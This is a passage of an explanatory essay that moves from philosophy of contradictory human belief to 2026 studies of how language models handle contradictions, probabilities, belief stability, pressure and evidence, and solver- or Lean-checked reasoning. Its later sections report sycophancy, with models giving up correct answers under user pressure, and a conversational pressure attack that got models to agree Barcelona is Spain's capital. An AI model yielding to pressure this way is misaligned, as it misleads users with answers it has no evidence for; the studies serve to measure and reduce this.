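The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a more basic difficulty. We can't observe beliefs, so we work out what a person believes from what she says and does. But her words are evidence of her beliefs only if we know what she means by them, and we work that out partly from what she believes. Davidson argued that to get started, we have to assume her beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true. This is his principle of charity. If a woman tells us that whales live in trees, are made of paper and have no bodies, the sensible conclusion is that she doesn't mean whales by "whales". The more contradictions we attribute to her, the less reason we have to attribute those beliefs, or any beliefs, to her.

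The principle of charity works well for the duck questions. Most people who seemed to contradict themselves had interpreted a question in two different ways, as they explained when the researchers asked. But Davidson's argument requires people to be only *largely* consistent, so it allows occasional mistakes. A participant who denies that whales have hair presumably agrees with us that whales are large, swim and breathe air. These shared beliefs are enough to establish what she means by "whale". If she sees her three answers together and wants to correct one, she is treating them as answers about the same animals, which supports the charge of inconsistency.

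Cherniak gives a similar reply to Quine, whose own principle of charity seemed to forbid attributing any inconsistencies. Someone who didn't try to keep her beliefs consistent would not count as having beliefs, but she only has to remove some of the contradictions that arise. He also shows that if we required more, we would have to say that Smith stopped believing his match had a flame while he looked into the tank. Since Smith wouldn't have touched the tip a second earlier or later, we would also have to say that he changed his mind back and forth for no reason. It is simpler to say that he believed it throughout and didn't think of it.

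Davidson himself accepted some cases of contradictory belief. Johnston describes Davidson's example of Carlos, who is about to take a driving test. Carlos believes that he will fail, because he has failed twice and his instructor is discouraging. That thought is so painful that he also comes to believe that he will not fail. Davidson thought the pain had split Carlos's beliefs in two. This is a direct contradiction, and unlike a mistake about whale hair it has a motive, so it plausibly needs a special explanation.

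Daniel Dennett recommended starting from the assumption that people are perfectly rational and weakening it as needed. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, objects that we would then expect every student to do very well in a first-year logic exam, and that nobody has a workable method for weakening the assumption. He recommends starting instead with what a person has asserted and what her senses have told her, then adding conclusions one inference at a time until we can explain what she does. To explain why she took an umbrella, we need a belief about black clouds, another about umbrellas, a wish to stay dry and a step or two of reasoning.

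Jago allows the starting set to be inconsistent. Someone who answered "no, yes, yes" about whales has not directly contradicted herself, but she can reach a contradiction in two steps. From "all mammals have hair" she can infer that if whales are mammals they have hair, and then that they do, which contradicts her first answer. We can describe her as not having yet taken those steps. The weakness of the method is that we choose the number of steps after seeing what she did. To predict anything, we would have to fix that number in advance, but Jago concedes that it varies by subject, since a physicist may reason very carefully about particles and hardly at all about footwear.

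### What a model has to predict

A model of human belief should contradict itself where people do, so a program isn't a model of a mind just because errors in its database make it inconsistent. In the Princeton results, asking the same questions in a different order more than halved the number of contradictions, which provides a simple test. An AGM agent fails this test because it would have no contradictions in either order. Belnap's computer also fails, because it would return the same answers in any order and never correct them.

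Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis used active logic to build a reasoner with a tiny short-term memory. It is a better model of people because it detects a contradiction only when both sides are in that memory. It should therefore answer a question better when the related questions it depends on come just before it. Cherniak would expect this of any creature with a similar memory. If the beliefs it recalled together did not have to meet a higher standard of consistency than the rest, it would never repair anything, and its beliefs would become too chaotic to count as beliefs. But such a model also needs a theory that predicts what comes to mind, such as whether the word "whale" will remind a person of mammals.

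Recalling the beliefs is not enough to notice the conflict, as the 8% in the helpful order show. People also have to work through the steps that connect the beliefs. A good model should predict that people miss more contradictions as the number of steps grows, and roughly how many more. Some people also notice a conflict and leave it unresolved, so a model that repairs every conflict it notices would be more consistent than they are. One reason participants could choose for keeping their answers was that the answers seemed inconsistent but they weren't sure what to do about it.

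There is much less evidence about which beliefs people give up. Sommer and Lombrozo recorded whether a change was aimed at the conflict, but did not report which of the three answers people preferred to change. Lewis gave up two beliefs about Princeton when giving up one would have been enough, and replaced them with a compromise, northeast–southwest. An AGM agent that held those two beliefs less firmly than the third would also drop both, but nothing in the theory would lead it to adopt the compromise.

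Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that people cling hardest to flattering beliefs about themselves. They cite a 1966 experiment in which people received electric shocks as an initiation into a group, and those who got stronger shocks liked the group more. On their explanation, a person who believes that she is sensible and that she suffered a good deal to join can't comfortably believe that the group is dull, so she gives up that last belief. They suggest that her belief that she is sensible survives because she has copies of it in many compartments. She might also just want it to be true. Either way, her ranking of which beliefs to keep differs from Gärdenfors's, which is based on how useful beliefs are in inquiry or deliberation. A model that used his ranking might reason better than she does, but it would wrongly predict that she finds the group dull.

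## How do language models handle contradictions and new evidence?

If a psychologist asks someone twice whether whales have hair, remembering the first time can affect the person's second answer. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, starts from the same state in every new conversation. Researchers can ask it the same question thirty times, change one word, or inspect the numbers inside it while it answers. But before they look for contradictions among its beliefs, they have to decide what counts as a belief.

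### What counts as a belief of a language model?

A model may give the same answer however often, and in whatever words, somebody asks the question. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this stability holds up when the context changes. They collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then added misleading text, such as a conversation in which other AI agents agreed on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Thirty identical answers are good evidence of what the model will output in the same setting, but weak evidence once the setting changes.

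Another candidate is a probability. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so we can read off the probability that its answer begins with "yes". We can also ask it to write a percentage. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) points out that these two figures can differ, so a model has no single probability for an answer.

Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes while it processes a statement. They train a small program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the statement is true, and they treat its prediction as the model's opinion. A probe may pick up information that doesn't appear in the model's written answer, but its output also depends on how the researchers built it.

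Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, instead examine whether a model endorses a statement, offers reasons for it and draws inferences from it. This resembles Perlis's test of whether an agent is willing to use a statement in its plans. This approach doesn't settle whether a model believes anything in the way people do, and the experiments don't depend on the answer.

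### Stored beliefs and stated ones

A model's answers depend on its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The context is the text of the conversation so far. A model can answer that Paris is in France because of its weights, but it can answer that a user's train leaves at 10:40 only if the context includes the departure time.

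The weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so new evidence can change an answer only by adding text. Suppose a user writes that her train leaves at 11:40, then adds "Sorry, 10:40." Both messages usually stay in the model's context, and the model must infer from their order and wording that the second replaces the first. In this respect it resembles the people who read about the warehouse fire, who remembered both the original report and the correction. This process has no equivalent of contraction in AGM, which removes a belief, or of the way an agent in step-logic stops carrying a belief forward.

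Some assistants also search a user's earlier conversations and copy relevant passages into the context. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) note in *BeliefShift* that finding an old statement this way doesn't show whether the user has since retracted it. A search for "train" might return the message about 11:40 without the apology that followed.

Corrections can also disappear too easily. Even if a user persuades a model in one conversation that whales have hair, the next conversation starts from the same weights, so the old answer comes back. To make the correction last, somebody has to retrain the model or save a note that the software adds to later conversations.

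### Contradictions between related answers

Suppose a case file states that either Ana or Ben has the key to the archive, but not both. A model judges that "Ana has the key" follows from the file. Asked separately, it judges that "Ben has the key" follows too. These answers can't both be right, though each might look plausible alone. The correct answer to both questions is "unknown", because the file doesn't specify which of them has the key.

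Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, built 390 such case files on topics such as schedules, access rules and diagnoses, each with five to eight related questions. For each question, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from the file, contradicted it, or was left open by it. Their main measure is the share of question sets whose answers could all be true together with the file. They ran their full set of methods on five open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

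Majority voting over repeated answers does not solve the problem, because each question is voted on separately. Salla and colleagues instead had the model translate each answer into a formal language. A separate program, a solver, then tested whether the new answer was compatible with the file and the earlier answers. If it wasn't, the solver identified a group of conflicting statements, and the model proposed a repair. This raised the share of consistent sets from 0.56 to 0.94. Most of the improvement came from checking, and repair added 0.05 to 0.10.

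A model could get a perfect score on this measure by answering "unknown" every time, since it would commit itself to nothing. But Salla and colleagues found that the proportion of "unknown" answers hardly changed. The models became much more consistent, though their accuracy on single questions hardly changed either. One possible reason is that the rule for choosing repairs retracts as few earlier answers as possible. If the model has wrongly answered that Ana has the key, it can restore consistency by answering that Ben does not.

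### Do the probabilities add up?

A program might use a model to estimate how likely it is that a source supports a claim. If the model returns 0.7 for "the source supports the claim" and 0.6 for "the source does not support the claim", the program's decision depends on which statement the programmer happened to ask about.

Li and colleagues looked for such conflicts in 160 items: 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions with background text. Each item had exactly one correct label out of three. For the sentence pairs, the labels were that one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add up to 1. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities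 they read in two ways.

| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with both probabilities on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probabilities it writes down | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of its first word | 0.293 | 41.7% |

When Qwen's probabilities were read from the first word of its answer, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Its errors were less than half as large when it wrote its probabilities out, so much of the incoherence may come from how the probabilities were read. Jev was also incoherent. Its errors were about five times as large as the random variation between repeated calls, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

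These failures are not universal. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 almost perfectly satisfied the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1. But this rule is only one consequence of the probability axioms, and a model can satisfy all the axioms while most of its probabilities are badly wrong.

### How well a belief survives other claims

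A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same high probability, but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as possible. If we then grant that Oslo is in Sweden, the belief about Norway collapses, while nothing comparable threatens the belief about Paris. This is the opening example of Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They start from the Lockean thesis, which equates belief with high probability, and from a stricter proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. Leitgeb requires that a belief stay probable when the agent supposes any claim that it does not disbelieve. Dies and colleagues turn this requirement into a score:

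stability of P = (number of claims x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of claims x)

Here x is any claim on a list, other than P, that the model does not disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability the model gives to any claim on the list that it believes. If P's probability stays above t for 88 out of 100 such claims x, its stability is 0.88.

The researchers used probes in 12 open models to estimate the probabilities, with sentences of the form "Given x, P." The typical model's average score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times about each one. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The 95% confidence interval lay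 entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, so the effect was often too small to be sure of.

The scores are hard to interpret. Most claims on these lists are unrelated. Accepting that Surat is in India should not change anyone's opinion about Oslo, so a careful reasoner would score close to 1. A low score therefore probably reflects sensitivity to irrelevant text more than a sensible response to evidence. A different way of estimating the conditional probabilities also produced much higher scores, although it ranked the beliefs similarly. Dies and colleagues warn against treating stability as a goal, because a false belief that survives all counterevidence would be very stable.

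Xu and colleagues found a related pattern without looking inside the models. For each fact, they also asked about neighbouring facts, such as other details of a mathematician's career. They compared the 35% of facts for which the model answered these neighbouring questions best with the 35% for which it answered them worst. When other agents gave misleading information, accuracy fell by 17.6% in the first group and 28.8% in the second. The model had answered the main question perfectly in both groups, so repeating that question would not have revealed the difference.

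### Changing too easily and not changing enough

Research on how models respond to disagreement began with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. Researchers traced it partly to training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly. Training models to stand by their answers could counter this, but a model that never changes its answer also ignores good evidence.

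Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four small open models abandoned correct answers under pressure and how often they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. In the first test, the user responded to a correct answer by suggesting a wrong one and asking whether the model was sure. On average over four datasets, Qwen3-8B gave up 17% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B gave up 74%. In the second test, models that had answered wrongly received a passage supporting the right answer, and they corrected between 54% and 64% of their mistakes. Some of the remaining failures may be due to inadequate evidence. Corrections were rarest, at 7% to 17%, on a dataset for which the researchers had to assemble the passages from Wikipedia pages, and these may not always have settled the question.

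Models can fail by giving up correct answers under pressure or by not correcting their mistakes, and training against one failure often made the other worse. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it gave up correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected mistakes also fell, by about 50 points. They also tried training for both goals together, but this failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

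The same problem appears in much stronger models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models on multiple-choice questions. A message endorsed an answer the model had not chosen, and the researchers varied the source of the endorsement. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%, which makes Opus look far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook, Opus still adopted it in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

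Opus's low rates are not in themselves a good result, because the model's original answer was wrong and the suggestion right for half of the questions, and the reverse for the other half. A model would therefore get half of its answers right whether it adopted every suggestion or none. To do better, it has to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Shapira and colleagues add that we should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, since even a reliable source is sometimes wrong.

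The researchers also found that the models followed the user's false suggestion about as often when told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. This suggests that the models treat what a user writes as evidence and give it too much weight, whatever role approval played in their training. In two small open models, the researchers then identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but they also corrected fewer mistakes when a reliable source pointed to the right answer.

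Users can pressure language models into abandoning even very basic claims. Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five claims, including that the Earth is not flat and that 2 + 2 = 4. They offered no evidence against these claims. In one conversation, they got the model to agree that it and the user were friends, that friends trust each other, and finally that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. Some of the newer models held out longer, but at least one line of attack worked against each of the five claims. The experiment shows that such conversations can happen but not how common they are. The researchers also counted a model as giving in if it only suspended judgement, which is a much milder response to a sceptical argument than declaring that the Earth is flat.

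### Measures that confuse the two failures

One imaginary model never changes an answer, another always adopts the latest suggestion, and a third changes its answer only when it gets good evidence.

| Model | Gives up right answers under mere pressure | Corrects wrong answers given good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | Never | Never |
| Pliable | Always | Always |
| Discerning | Never | Always |

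A test that only applies pressure gives a perfect score both to a model that never changes its answer and to one that changes it only for good reasons. If the test only supplies good evidence, the second model can't be distinguished from one that always gives in. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that tests of whether a model yields cannot show why it does. The fall to 33.8% that Xu and colleagues measured is ambiguous for this reason, since agreement among several independent agents on an obscure question is some evidence that they are right, and a sensible person might defer to them too.

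Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, designed one experiment to estimate the effects of evidence and pressure separately. They wrote 36 scenarios, each about one claim, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics. They then compared four versions of each scenario, with or without a relevant new fact and with or without somebody pushing for that conclusion.

The results depended on the type of question. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between supporting the claim, opposing it and being uncertain, evidence shifted its answers by 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, while pressure shifted them by 0.12. When it had to recommend an action, pressure shifted its answers by 0.18 and evidence had almost no effect. A hospital that tested only the model's opinions would misjudge how evidence and pressure affect its recommendations.

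Guo and Cui also show that subtracting the effect of pressure from the effect of evidence can produce a misleadingly high score. When Llama-3.1-8B had to give a probability, evidence moved its answer by only 0.6 percentage points on average, while pressure moved it 8.6 points away from the answer it was urged to give. Subtracting gives 9.2 points, even though the model barely responded to the evidence on average and pressure still influenced its answer.

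### A model that proposes and a program that checks

Since training can trade one failure for the other, some researchers leave the model fallible and have a separate program do part of the reasoning. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, built a system of this kind called LLM+ASP. Answer set programming, or ASP, is a language for rules with exceptions. In ASP, the default about Tweety can look like this:

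flies(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X)

This means that X flies if X is a bird and the program cannot derive that X is a penguin. An ASP solver works out what follows from such rules, and LLM+ASP uses one in a loop:

1. The language model reads a problem in ordinary English and writes an ASP program for it.
2. The solver runs the program and returns its solutions or an error message.
3. The model reads this output and either accepts the result or rewrites the program.
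4. The loop continues until the model accepts a result or runs out of attempts.

Ishay and Lee tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, on logic puzzles, planning and reasoning with defaults. The models averaged 51.3% working alone, 54.6% when they wrote programs for the solver but could not revise them, and 78.0% when they could, so most of the benefit came from revision. The choice of logic also mattered. On one test of default reasoning, where guessing would give about 33%, the models averaged 35.8% with a monotonic solver and over 90% with ASP.

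The solver guarantees that its solutions follow from the program, but it cannot check whether the program matches what the puzzle's author meant. On three sets of puzzles, revision reduced the number of programs that would not run from 360 to 18, because the solver reports such errors. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong solution rose slightly, from 117 to 127. The language model also decides whether to accept a result. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for the weaker DeepSeek V3.

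### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, the checker can make that decision itself. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small part of it, called the kernel, tests every step of a proof against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version for Lean, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns problems whose best solution takes too long to find, so people settle for a good one. In MAX-CUT, for example, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Aaronson explained years before the proof, in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research*, that the conjecture implies a limit for MAX-CUT and dozens of other problems: no fast method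 can always get closer to the best solution than a certain known method does, unless P = NP, meaning that we can quickly solve every problem whose solutions we can quickly check.

According to Aaronson's October post, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The kernel tests only the finished proof, so a model can make any number of false starts and contradict itself along the way, and nobody has to trust that process.

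The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, assuming that the kernel has no bugs and the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove their consistency from those axioms alone. The kernel does not guarantee that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture.

A small mistake in a definition could make a theorem almost trivial, and the kernel would still accept its proof. For example, to prove that a problem is hard in the relevant sense, researchers show how to translate other hard problems into it quickly. If the formal definition left out the word "quickly", a translation could solve the original problem, however long that took, and output an easy case with the same answer. People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

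Physicists use a set of equations called Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A famous prize problem asks, among other things, for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics. OpenAI's models produced a proof in ordinary language on 9 September 2026 and finished a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on 16 October, according to a company announcement quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. Five outside physicists then compared the Lean version with the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they were satisfied that it solved the existence part, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof. They could rely on Lean to check the individual steps of the Lean version, which is about a million lines long.

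Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disagreed in another blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. He argues that OpenAI proved only this weak form. He objects to what was proved rather than to any step of the proof, so running the kernel again would not answer him. Someone has to compare the Lean theorem with the official description and decide whether they require the same thing.

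Many questions cannot be stated formally. A solver could check the arithmetic in an antibiotic prescription, but somebody still has to judge whether a colleague's message contains evidence about the patient or only applies pressure.
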